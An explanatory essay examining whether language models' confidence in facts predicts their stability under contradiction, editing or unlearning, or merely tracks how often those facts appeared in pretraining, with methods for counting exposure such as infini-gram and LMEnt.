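# Does confidence predict how firmly a language model holds a fact, or only how often it saw it?

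## Confidence, resistance to change and exposure in training

A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text. After this stage, called pretraining, it can answer many factual questions, some far more reliably than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models answered a question, were given a sentence contradicting their answer, and then answered again. The paper illustrates this with a well-known film, *The Dark Knight*, directed by Christopher Nolan, and a little-known one, *Supercock*, directed by Gus Trikonis. For the second film, the contradicting sentence was "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, switched to the false answer on 84.6% of the questions about little-known subjects and 53.8%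 of those about well-known ones, with about 150 questions in each group. All five models switched more often on the little-known subjects.

Models also tend to report more confidence about famous subjects. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models, including Llama 4 Maverick, to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They typically gave a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. However, they gave these ratings after seeing the contradicting text, so the ratings may not match their confidence beforehand.

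The facts a model states with high confidence also seem to be the ones it keeps when challenged. This association across facts, the confidence-stability correlation, has two quite different explanations. Confidence might reflect something like a belief, roughly a state that supports the answer, fits with related answers and governs how the model responds to evidence. Alternatively, Nolan's name may have appeared beside the film's title many thousands of times in the pretraining text, and the repetition may have separately raised the model's confidence and made its answer harder to change. In that case, a confidence score indicates how often the model saw a fact and perhaps nothing more about how firmly the model holds it.

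### Four ways to measure confidence

A confidence measure is any score of how sure a model is of an answer before anyone challenges that answer. The most direct is answer probability. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). If a model splits "Gus Trikonis" into three tokens and assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 (invented figures), the answer probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18. Each extra token lowers the product, so long names tend to score worse than short ones. Researchers can correct for this by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which here is about 0.56.

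Researchers can measure agreement among samples without access to these probabilities. They ask the same question many times, and the model samples each token according to its probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. If seven out of ten answers name Trikonis, two name Nutter and one names somebody else, the agreement is 0.7. The researchers must decide beforehand to count "Trikonis" and "It was Gus Trikonis" as the same answer.

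A stated rating is the model's written answer when asked how confident it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its own earlier answer and offers ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). A model that picks "Likely" for Trikonis gets a score between 0.6 and 0.7. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes two measures that are intermediate between a rating and a probability. For P(True), the researcher opens a fresh chat, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of the two option letters. P(IK) works the same way, except that the researcher asks whether the model knows the answer before it has given one. The paper treats each number as a probability of being correct only after it has been recalibrated on questions with known answers.

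The last measure uses a probe instead of the model's output. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used true statements ("The city of Surat is located in India"), false ones, and statements about invented places such as Norminsk. Their probe computes probabilities for True, False and Neither from the activations, and the probability of True serves as the confidence score. This score may also depend partly on how familiar the statement is to the model, because in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), probes separated true from false statements less well as the statements became less like ordinary text.

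### What it means for an answer to survive

In a stability test, a researcher tries to change a model's answer and records whether the answer survives. The simplest method is to contradict the answer in the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The answer survives if the model then repeats it. But the model may instead hedge, list several names, or give a new wrong one. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, such responses made up between 22% (Llama) and 51% (Gemini) of the responses on obscure questions, and the main analysis excluded them. Counting every departure from the original answer as a loss would give a different survival rate.

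A fact's survival rate depends on the set-up of the test as well as the scoring. Jeripity Venkata found that, with the same questions and the same false sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the contradicting sentence 99.1% of the time when it appeared on its own, but 85.1% of the time when the conversation already contained Claude's own answer.

*Certainty robustness* (2026) applies milder pressure, following each answer with "Are you sure?" It counts correct answers that turn wrong separately from wrong answers that turn correct. Llama-4-Scout rose from 73 correct answers to 79, even though six of its correct answers turned wrong. Measuring how far confidence moves, instead of counting changed answers, can also show that a model has become less confident in an answer it keeps. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tracks confidence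 in the first answer, whether or not the model ends up choosing it, on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). A move from 75% to 98% is a change of about 2.8 on that scale.

The remaining tests change the model's weights. Knowledge editing is a small, targeted change meant to replace one fact, such as making the model name David Nutter as the director of *The Dark Knight*. The original answer, Nolan, survives if the edited model still gives him a higher probability than Nutter, or names him when the question is reworded. Unlearning tries to remove a fact without replacing it. Here the answer survives if the model can still produce it. Stricter tests also rephrase the question, offer the answer as one of several options, or briefly retrain the model on related material to see whether the answer returns. Papers on both methods tend to report a success rate, so the survival rate is 100% minus that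 figure.

Further fine-tuning trains the model on new text, which may contain a counterfactual answer (a false answer to a real question) or be unrelated to the fact. The first tests whether the false answer directly replaces the original, and the second tests whether the model forgets the original. In both cases, the original answer survives if the model still gives it after a fixed amount of training, and the number of training steps before the model stops giving it can serve as a graded score.

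### A famous subject with an obscure attribute

Exposure here means the number of times a fact appeared in the pretraining text, with its subject and answer together. It differs from the subject's popularity, which is usually measured by Wikipedia page views. Far more documents mention Dante with Florence, his birthplace, than with Bella, his mother's name, but the popularity measure is the same for both facts because both are about Dante. Popularity only limits how high exposure can be, since the documents that contain both subject and answer cannot outnumber those that contain the subject. An obscure film may come close to that limit for one fact if nearly every page that mentions the film also names its director.

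Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mention a question's subject, its answer, or both. All three counts correlated with accuracy overall. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the separate counts for subject and answer, which measure popularity, no longer did. This limits their use for the rarest facts, where a researcher would most like to know whether a confident answer depends on anything besides repetition.

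Researchers still use page views in place of exposure counts, which are hard to obtain. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, point out that counting over a whole pretraining corpus takes massive computation or gives noisy estimates, and that the developers of models such as GPT-3 did not release the corpus. The terminology can hide this substitution. Jeripity Venkata defines "parametric strength" as exposure frequency but measures it by the subject's monthly page views, so the result about famous and obscure questions is strictly about popularity.

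### How strongly exposure predicts recall

For exposure to produce both confidence and stability, it must at least affect whether a model has learned a fact, and there is good early evidence that it does. Kandpal and colleagues found that the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model released in 2022, rose from 25% on trivia questions with 10 relevant training documents to above 55% on those with 10,000. This is probably not because questions about rare facts are harder, since people who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The team also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters, deleted the documents relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy on those questions fell sharply where many documents had been deleted and barely changed where few had been. This is causal evidence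 that exposure affects recall, but not that it affects confidence or resistance to change.

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions on subjects of widely varying popularity, which later studies of stability have borrowed. Popularity predicted correct answers there too, but the correlation across individual questions was only roughly 0.4 for the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, and about 0.1 for one of the smallest. The correlation is weak partly because a model can guess some answers without having seen the fact, as when it infers a person's nationality from their name, which it can often do.

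In the more recent *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a figure that looks far stronger. They studied OLMo, a model whose developers published its pretraining corpus and its checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training). For 1,197 facts in twelve languages, they counted the documents in which subject and answer occur together. At the 400,000-step checkpoint, the logarithm of that count correlated with the probability of correct recall at r = 0.93.

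OLMo gave one answer per question, and the team scored it right or wrong, so the *probability* of recall behind the 0.93 correlation must come from averaging over groups of facts with similar counts. Averaging removes the variation between individual facts, which raises the correlation. For example, if five equally large groups have recall rates of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, the correlation between group rank and recall is 1 across the groups but 0.28 across the individual facts. The gap between 0.93 for OLMo and 0.4 for PopQA therefore does not by itself mean that exposure is a much better predictor than popularity of whether a model recalls a single fact. The two results also differ in data and in measure (OLMo's uses document counts, PopQA's page views).

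In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also tested individual facts by looking for the frequency cut-off that best separated recalled from unrecalled facts in each language. In English, after they removed facts with identical names in another language, the best cut-off classified 751 of 914 facts correctly, while guessing "recalled" every time would have classified 747 correctly. The cut-off helped most in Spanish, with 546 of 933 correct against 497 for the better constant guess. Exposure may well matter more than these margins suggest, because a single cut-off is crude and the model recalled most of the English facts, which left little room to improve on guessing. Transfer between languages also complicates the results, since OLMo could answer some questions in Arabic or Greek by drawing on English text. Still, frequency leaves much of the variation among individual facts unexplained, and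 a confidence measure could in principle account for some of it.

### Why a forecast of stability would matter

A probe that tells true statements from false ones may have found only a pattern in the wording. If its readings also predict which answers will later change under pressure, that is better evidence that it has found a state the model uses. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) criticize probing studies for rarely checking this. They put 100 statements in front of a true one and asked models whether the true one was correct. Models withdrew their assent more often when the 100 statements concerned invented entities than when they came from well-known fiction. With invented entities, they in many cases withdrew it for over half of the statements they had accepted before. The experiment varied the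 familiarity of the 100 added statements rather than of the fact being tested, and the team inferred that familiarity from how they had built the statements.

The 2026 study by Dies and colleagues comes closer to the forecast. For each statement P that a model accepts, they placed other statements the model does not reject in front of it, one at a time ("Given x, P"). P's stability score is the share of those statements that leave the probe's support for P above a threshold. They then paired statements with nearly equal probe confidence but different stability scores, and challenged the model three times on each. Confidence in the lower-scoring statement changed more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject area, counting gains as well as losses. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36. With those cautions, Dies and colleagues present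 the result as evidence that their score captures a difference in resilience that confidence alone misses.

Pairs with equal probe confidence can still differ in exposure. Dies and colleagues tested twelve models and found that, after removing what confidence predicts, 99.0% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, meaning that the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models. Shared exposure would also produce that pattern. When Kandpal and colleagues compared five pretraining corpora, the rank correlations between their document counts for the same trivia questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one developer's corpus is probably rare in another's. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between models cannot separate structure inside the models from features of the statements, and frequency in the pretraining text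 is one such feature.

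## What would make exposure a confounder

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Exposure is an obvious candidate, but whether this is evidence against belief depends on the intermediate causes through which exposure affects confidence and stability.

### Three causal accounts

On the separate-effects account, exposure raises confidence and stability independently:

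confidence ← exposure → stability

Repetition might raise the probability of "Nolan" after the title *The Dark Knight* and spread the association across more of the network's weights, so that an edit misses part of it. If so, a researcher who already knew the exposure would learn nothing more about stability from the confidence score.

The belief-formation account puts a belief-like state in the middle:

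exposure → belief-like state → confidence and stability

Here the model read many pages that named Nolan as the film's director and came to believe it, and its confidence and resistance to correction are both signs of that belief. The belief-like state is a mediator, a variable through which exposure affects both confidence and resistance. Exposure is still a common cause in the statistical sense, but comparing only facts with equal exposure removes much of the difference in belief that the researcher wanted to detect. It is like testing whether pianists' confidence reflects their skill by comparing only pianists who have practiced for the same number of hours.

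On the several-causes account, exposure is one influence among others:

confidence ← exposure → stability, and confidence ← other causes → stability

The other causes might include how well an answer fits with what else the model has learned, how much the pretraining documents agreed, or how easily the model can guess the answer from the subject's name. If so, confidence carries information about stability that exposure does not. This account leaves open whether confidence reflects belief, because agreement among documents looks like evidence for an answer, while being easy to guess from a name does not.

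### What remains after adjusting for exposure

The usual way to adjust for a third variable is the partial correlation. Let C be confidence, S stability and E exposure, and let r(C,S) be the correlation between confidence and stability across facts. The partial correlation, with exposure held constant, is

r(C,S | E) = [r(C,S) − r(C,E) × r(S,E)] / √{[1 − r(C,E)²] × [1 − r(S,E)²]}

The product r(C,E) × r(S,E) is the correlation that confidence and stability would have if exposure were their only link. The numerator subtracts this product, and the denominator rescales the result to the variation that exposure doesn't explain. The formula removes only straight-line relationships with exposure, which is one reason to use the logarithm of exposure instead of the raw count.

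Suppose confidence correlates with exposure at 0.6 and stability correlates with exposure at 0.5 (invented figures). If confidence and stability correlate at 0.30, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0, so no association remains after controlling for exposure. If they correlate at 0.50, the numerator is 0.20, the denominator is about 0.69, and the partial correlation is about 0.29. In the second case, exposure alone accounts for 25% of the variation in stability, and exposure and confidence together account for about 31%. The difference of about six percentage points is the incremental validity of confidence, which is how much confidence improves a prediction that already uses exposure.

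A partial correlation of zero fits the separate-effects account and a belief-like state that exposure determines completely equally well. A partial correlation of 0.29 fits both the several-causes account and a single belief-like state that depends only partly on exposure. To produce correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.50 by itself, such a state would have to correlate with exposure at √(0.6 × 0.5 / 0.50), or about 0.77. Measurement error in exposure can also produce a positive partial correlation under the separate-effects account. The calculation can therefore show whether confidence is useful for forecasting stability, but not what kind of state, if any, confidence reflects.

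### A rational agent would also be sensitive to frequency

An ideally rational reader of the same text would also become more confident in a fact, and harder to talk out of it, the more often the text stated it. So "it is only frequency" is not a complete objection to the idea that a model believes what it answers.

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) built such a reader to compare with a language model. It is a Bayesian agent, which assigns each claim a degree of belief, called a credence, and revises it by the rules of probability. Every sentence of the form "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture" counts as one observation that he studied there. Each possible answer starts with a count of one, and its credence is its count divided by the total for all answers.

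With only two candidates for the director of *Supercock*, ten sentences naming Trikonis would give him a credence of 11/12, or about 0.92. A thousand sentences would give him 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999. Hase and colleagues also calculate how much weight a new claim needs to reach a probability of at least 0.95. In the two-candidate case, Nutter would need 208 sentences to reach that threshold against ten for Trikonis, and 19,018 against a thousand. Exposure therefore determines both the agent's credence and how many sentences it takes to overturn it. Facts with equal exposure would not differ in confidence, so a researcher who adjusted for exposure would find no correlation between confidence and firmness, even though this agent's beliefs are the experiment's standard of rationality.

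Where the sentences disagree, the same agent can be equally confident of two facts and yet hold one far more firmly. Eight sentences for Trikonis and none for Nutter give Trikonis a credence of 0.9, and so do 899 for Trikonis and 99 for Nutter. Eight more sentences naming Nutter would make the two names equally likely in the first case, but it would take 800 in the second. A confidence score shows which way the evidence points but not how much of it there is. If exposure still predicts stability among facts of equal confidence, that is also compatible with belief.

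In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) hypothesized that frequently seen facts are harder to unlearn because the model's "belief" in them is stronger, citing Hase and colleagues for the term. Their experiments found that frequent facts are harder to unlearn, but this doesn't show that stronger belief is the reason, because the separate-effects account predicts the same result.

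### Repetition is not evidence

The Bayesian defense of frequency depends on treating each sentence as a separate observation. A thousand web pages that copy one encyclopedia entry are closer to one observation than to a thousand. If the entry were wrong, a reader who counted sentences would hold the falsehood as firmly as a truth repeated equally often. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their corpus so that the most frequent answer to each question was also the most probable one under the rule that produced the sentences. Nobody can guarantee this for text from the web.

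Repeating a fact may add little evidence for it. For the Krishnan study, the team wrote biographies of made-up people and included ten times as many versions for one group, changing the wording but keeping the birthday, university, employer and other details the same. The extra versions gave no independent support for any detail, but the models still kept more of this group's details after unlearning by two of the three methods. The third method removed almost nothing from either group. A sensible reader might also become more confident after seeing the same detail in ten biographies, but would become less confident after learning that they all came from one list.

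There is also a more general reason to doubt that models weigh what they read as evidence. Hase and colleagues point out that pretraining text is static, so learning to predict the next token does not require a model to learn to revise its beliefs as news arrives. They mention a partial exception from Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), who found that during fine-tuning models sometimes rely more on the data that will be more useful for predicting later data, which suggests some sensitivity to a source's reliability.

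I do not think, though, that bad evidence settles whether a state is a belief either way. A person who believes a rumor after hearing it from ten people who all heard it from the same neighbor has reasoned badly, but still believes it. Whether a state is a belief therefore has to depend on what the state does once it exists, not on how it originated.

### Criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for an internal representation to count as belief-like, which a model can meet to varying degrees. The first is accuracy on facts the model should know. The second is coherence, which requires consistency across negations, combinations and rewordings of a statement. The third is uniformity, which requires the same representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.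 The fourth is use, which requires the model to draw on the representation to produce its output, so that artificially switching "true" to "false" inside the network makes its answers worse.

Accuracy does little to separate belief from exposure. Test sets have to contain well-settled facts, and Herrmann and Levinstein warn that other properties coincide with truth on such sets, such as being true and easy to verify online. Appearing often in the pretraining text is probably another. Coherence is a harder test. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to the data for one type of probe, and its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A belief that Surat is in India would give a model reason to reject "Surat is not located in India", but a bare association between the two names would not, since the sentence contains both.

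A language model can recall facts without assigning coherent probabilities to them. Hase and colleagues trained an 83-million-parameter model that memorized more than 90% of 100,000 facts. Even before any editing, it did not assign coherent probabilities to a statement and its negation, or to other logically related sentences. The team then edited individual facts, including some that should have changed the answer to a related question. For example, changing the writer Grace Stone Coates's university changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician", according to the Bayesian agent. After edits of this kind, the model gave the agent's new answer to the related question only 1% of the time.

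Hase and colleagues list several possible causes of the failure after editing: the editing method, the model's inability to keep its beliefs consistent, and mere imitation of its training data. The incoherence before editing cannot have come from the editing method, and it is good evidence that repetition can produce accurate recall without a belief-like state. However, the model was very small, and the team acknowledges that larger models have logical abilities it lacked.

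Stability is not among the four criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether belief requires a particular relation between a model's states at different times. They suggest that some beliefs should perhaps survive new information within a conversation, and refer to the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, for whom stability is central. Leitgeb's *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014) connects rational belief with a probability that stays high as one supposes other things. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, a set of slides from Munich, defines a proposition X as stable at a threshold r if P(X | Y) > r for every proposition Y that is compatible with X and has nonzero probability.

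In a fair lottery with ten tickets and exactly one winner, the probability that ticket 10 loses is 0.9. Supposing that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 10 is compatible with ticket 10 losing, but it lowers that probability to 0.5. This does not exceed a threshold of one half, so the proposition is not stable. Now suppose someone gives a probability of 0.9 to Trikonis having directed *Supercock* and considers only whether he did or did not. No compatible supposition can lower that probability, so this proposition is stable, although its probability is the same as in the lottery.

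Some stability tests fit Leitgeb's condition better than others. The condition can require belief in "the director is Trikonis" to survive the supposition "this text names Nutter as the director", which could be true of an unreliable text. It does not require the belief to survive the supposition "the director is Nutter", because the two are incompatible. A model that drops its answer after reading the contradicting sentence may have treated that sentence as true, and testing only resistance does not show whether that was a mistake. The score that Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad developed in 2026 comes closer to the condition, since its suppositions are statements that the model does not reject.

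Other philosophers doubt that stability and belief are so closely linked. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that rational belief cannot be stably high credence. *Pluralism about Belief States*, a reply to Leitgeb, proposes that there may be several kinds of all-or-nothing state, each of which plays some of the roles he gives to belief. A model could then have a stable state that isn't the one that guides its answers or coheres with them. Grace Helton holds that a mental state is a belief only if it has a certain capacity for revision in response to conflicting evidence. On her view, an answer that thousands of repetitions had made immune to every correction, however well supported, would be firmly stored but would not be a belief.

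### Keeping only the correct answers

Many stability tests begin with answers that the model got right. Hase and colleagues say that nearly all evaluations of editing measure how well a method turns true answers into false ones. In 2025, Dies and colleagues calculated the retraction rate as a share of the true statements the model initially accepted. This is reasonable, since a model cannot retract what it never accepted. It also has little effect on their main comparison, because they tested the same accepted statements in both the fictional and the invented contexts. It becomes a problem when a researcher keeps only the correct answers and then compares frequent facts with rare ones, because the rare facts in that set are unusual.

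Suppose a test covers 400 frequent facts and 400 rare ones. In each group, half of the answers are easy to guess from the subject's name, which raises confidence, and half are supported by other facts the model knows, which raises stability. The two properties are unrelated, so each combination covers 100 frequent and 100 rare facts. The model answers 95 of every 100 frequent facts correctly, whatever their properties. Of the rare facts, it gets 80 of the 100 with both properties, 50 of the 100 in each group with only one, and 10 of the 100 with neither. If only correctly answered facts are kept, 190 rare facts remain. Of these, 130 (68%) are easy to guess, compared with half of all rare facts, and the same percentage are supported by other facts. Confidence and stability are therefore higher for the remaining rare facts than for rare facts generally, which makes exposure appear to matter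 less than it does.

Selection can also distort the relationship between confidence and stability at a fixed level of exposure. Of the 130 surviving rare facts that are easy to guess, 80 (62%) have the support that makes them stable, compared with 50 (83%) of the 60 that are not easy to guess. The facts with higher confidence look less stable, although the two properties were unrelated before the selection, because a rare fact without one advantage usually needed the other to get into the set. Matching facts on exposure would not remove this distortion, and if the two properties had been related initially, the distortion could hide a real association.

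Including wrong answers avoids the selection, but a wrong answer may never have appeared alongside its subject in the training data. Its exposure would then be zero even if the correct answer appeared often, so researchers would have to count both the answer the model gave and the correct one.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Matching facts on exposure or confidence can show that one variable predicts stability beyond the other, but it provides little evidence about belief. Two other tests provide more direct evidence. In the first, researchers give a model facts that appear equally often but differ in content, for example one supported by independent documents and one repeated in copies of a single document. A belief-like state should respond to this difference, unlike a record of repetition. The second test checks whether an answer is consistent with the model's answers about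 related facts, and whether those related answers change when the original answer changes.

| Test | Separate-effects account | Belief-formation account | Several-causes account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts matched on exposure: does confidence still predict stability? | No. | Only as far as the belief-like state varies at equal exposure. Not at all if exposure determines it completely. | Yes, through the other causes. |
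| Facts matched on confidence: does exposure still predict stability? | Yes, because exposure affects stability by its own route. | Yes if confidence misses the amount of evidence behind the belief. Little or not at all if confidence captures the whole state. | Usually yes, for the part of exposure's effect that confidence misses. |
| Equal exposure, different content: do confidence and stability differ? | No. | Yes. Both should be higher for the better-supported fact. | Yes if the content changes one of the other causes, which may be as superficial as an easily guessed name. |
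| Coherence: do answers about related facts fit, and change together? | Only as far as each related fact's own exposure produces a fit. Changing one answer should leave the others alone. | Yes, and a change to one answer should carry over to those that depend on it. | Only if support from related facts is among the other causes. |

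## Measuring how often a model saw a fact

Researchers can match two facts on exposure only as accurately as they can estimate how often the model saw each one. The crudest estimates use how well known the subject is, which anyone can look up. The most direct ones trace every mention of the subject to the training step that contained it.

### Page views, links and ratings

Wikipedia page views are the number of visits to a subject's article over some period. They are available for nearly every subject in the usual question sets and can be used with any model, including those with secret training data. But they measure how often people looked up a subject rather than how often anyone wrote about it. If an actor dies after a model has finished training, visits to the pages of his films can multiply even though the model's training data hasn't changed.

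Link counts measure how many other facts or pages point to an entity. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia and defined a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the graph that point to its answer. This score correlated positively with the answer's page views and with how often its name appears in English Wikipedia. However, the score ignores the fact's subject. Few pages mention Menangle Park, a suburb on the edge of Sydney, but the fact that it is in Australia gets Australia's very high score. Counting the hyperlinks in Wikipedia articles misses later mentions of an entity, because the site's style guide recommends linking only the first mention in each article.

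General word frequency is an even cruder measure. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) scores countries by how common their names are in a mixture of web pages, Wikipedia and news, so it can compare models on the same scale whether or not their training data is public. This kind of score measures how common a single name is rather than how often a fact appears, and it also counts other meanings of the name, such as the bird in the case of "Turkey".

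A researcher could also ask a language model to rate how well known a fact is. Unlike page views, such a rating could differ between two facts about the same person, such as Dante's birthplace and his mother's name. But the rating doesn't show how much text it is based on, and if it comes from the model under test, it may do little more than restate that model's confidence.

### Counting the subject and answer together

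Where developers have published the training text, researchers can count how often a subject and its answer appear near each other. One tool for this is infini-gram, which quickly counts strings of tokens in very large corpora. Its index of Dolma, the corpus behind the early OLMo models, covers about 3.4 billion documents and 2.6 trillion tokens. To count mentions of the director of *Supercock*, a researcher would search for "Supercock" and "Trikonis" together. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count medical diagnoses alongside related concepts, describes the tool's limits. The two strings must fall within 1,000 tokens of each other, the count becomes an estimate if either string appears more than 500,000 times, and a query can list at most four alternative names joined by "or".

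Other studies use a different window. Liu and colleagues counted documents that contain both names, which may be many pages apart. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) requires both names in the same sentence, such as one saying that Boeing Commercial Airplanes manufactures the Boeing 747. This rules out many accidental pairings but misses any fact spread over two sentences.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs of names appeared together in the token sequences that OLMo processed during training. These sequences are often shorter than a document, so two names in one document may never have appeared in the same sequence. Searching about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took around a day on 900 processors. The sequence counts correlated at 0.99 with document counts, which were slightly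 higher. Either method therefore seems adequate for the final total, but only sequence counts show how many times the model had seen a fact at each stage of training.

None of these searches checks that the text states the fact. Merullo and colleagues rely on earlier work that found co-occurrence to be an accurate stand-in for factual relations, but they are more cautious about common-sense ones. For example, counting how often "researching history" appears with "historian" would miss most of the text from which a model might learn what a historian does. Counts for some factual pairs are also inaccurate. A case-insensitive search for "Dante" and "Bella", his mother's name, would find a lot of Italian writing about Dante that never mentions her, because *bella* is Italian for "beautiful".

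### Josh Allen and the Buffalo Bills

Entity linking matches each mention in a text to a particular person, place or thing rather than to a string of letters. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with the Wikipedia article on Josh Allen, quarterback of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. During training, the model processes the article as two separate chunks. The first chunk introduces "Joshua Patrick Allen" as the quarterback and refers to his team as "the Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team". The second describes his work for a children's hospital in the city of Buffalo.

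The table applies three ways of counting to the fact that Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills. Its third passage is an invented sentence about another Josh Allen, then a linebacker for the Jacksonville Jaguars.

| Passage | States the fact? | "Josh Allen" and "Buffalo Bills" in one sentence | "Allen" and "Buffalo" in one chunk | Entity linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chunk of the article | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
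| Second chunk, on the hospital | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Josh Allen's sack helped the Jaguars beat the Buffalo Bills" | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The strict search misses the true statement because the article gives Allen's full name, and it counts the sentence about the wrong man, so its total of one is right only by accident. A looser search that catches more names counts all three passages. Entity linking counts only the true statement, provided it identifies the linebacker correctly. But even a perfect linker detects only that both entities are present. It would count many passages for Patrick Mahomes, the quarterback of the Kansas City Chiefs, and the Buffalo Bills, because his team often plays them.

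### How LMEnt finds its mentions

LMEnt consists of a copy of English Wikipedia with labelled entities and twelve models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on it. The text has 3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million chunks, and the models have between 170 million and 1 billion parameters. Each entity has a unique identifier, and the labels come from three sources. The first is the hyperlinks that Wikipedia's editors added. The second is an entity-linking program, which uses the surrounding text to choose between candidates and gives a confidence score. It linked "Buffalo" in the hospital passage to the city with a score of 0.98. The third is a program that groups expressions referring to the same thing, so "the team" and "their" get the same identifier as "Buffalo Bills". The researchers labelled whole articles before splitting them, so they could use the first chunk to identify "Allen" in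 the second. LMEnt also records the training step in which a model processed each chunk.

To test the labels, the team retrieved chunks for 1,000 entities by identifier and by string search, then asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each chunk really mentioned the entity. LMEnt's retrieval by identifier found more correct chunks than string search for 66.3% to 80.4% of the entities, depending on the type of string search. As the searches returned more chunks, at least 97% of LMEnt's remained correct. That share fell to 84% for a case-sensitive search on the entity's main name and to 27% for a search that ignored case and included every alias. Adding aliases made string search worse overall because the wrong matches outweighed the additional correct ones.

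This comparison favors entity linking, but it is a limited test of exposure counts. For entities with more than 100 retrieved chunks, the judge saw a random sample of 100 from each method, so a win there shows cleaner results but not more mentions found. The judge also read only a short stretch of text around each mention and often couldn't tell what a pronoun referred to, so the test is weak evidence of how much pronouns add. It also covers single entities, whereas exposure depends on pairs of entities. When matching facts by exposure, the main concern is errors that differ from fact to fact. If string search missed half the mentions of every fact, the ranking would stay the same, but it overcounts "Buffalo" and probably counts "Trikonis" almost correctly.

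The number of chunks mentioning both subject and answer tracked LMEnt-1B's accuracy on PopQA more closely than the page views of either or separate counts of the two. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in three models from other developers, including OLMo-2-1B, whose training data went far beyond Wikipedia. Entity-linked counts from Wikipedia may therefore be a better proxy for exposure than page views, even for models trained on much other text.

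### What a single count leaves out

The count for one answer doesn't show how often rival answers appeared. Trikonis might appear with *Supercock* in 50 documents, while Nutter, a rival answer, might appear with it in none or in 40. When Gottesman and colleagues tested whether a model would adopt a false answer from its prompt, they counted how often the subject had appeared with each answer, and both counts mattered. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses a simpler adjustment, the share of the subject's documents that mention the answer. This share may be low because rival answers are common or because most documents about a film don't discuss its director.

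A model's answer can also depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when asked about him under his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on PopQA, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B was right in 23.7% of pairs. Accuracy was associated with the frequency of the name used, and often also with the entity's total frequency across all its names. Counting only one name therefore misses useful exposure, but counting all of them may overstate how much exposure helps the model answer a question about "Jack Back".

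Gottesman and colleagues found a related pattern among facts that appeared in more than 1,000 training steps. The facts LMEnt-1B answered correctly had a higher proportion of steps that named both the subject and the answer outright, instead of using a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president". For facts that appeared in ten or fewer steps, every step named both outright, whether or not the model answered correctly. The researchers did not vary the wording experimentally, so some other feature of the facts could explain the difference.

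Frequency also doesn't fully explain which facts a model learns and forgets. The LMEnt paper tested LMEnt-1B on PopQA every 20,000 steps and grouped the facts by how many chunks in the preceding interval had mentioned both subject and answer. Frequent facts changed more often both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts with over 1,000 such chunks and learned 8% of those with between 1 and 10. Some of this forgetting is unsurprising, because the model had more of the frequent facts right to begin with and so had more of them to forget. Answers that the model only just gets right may also flip between tests even if the model has changed little.

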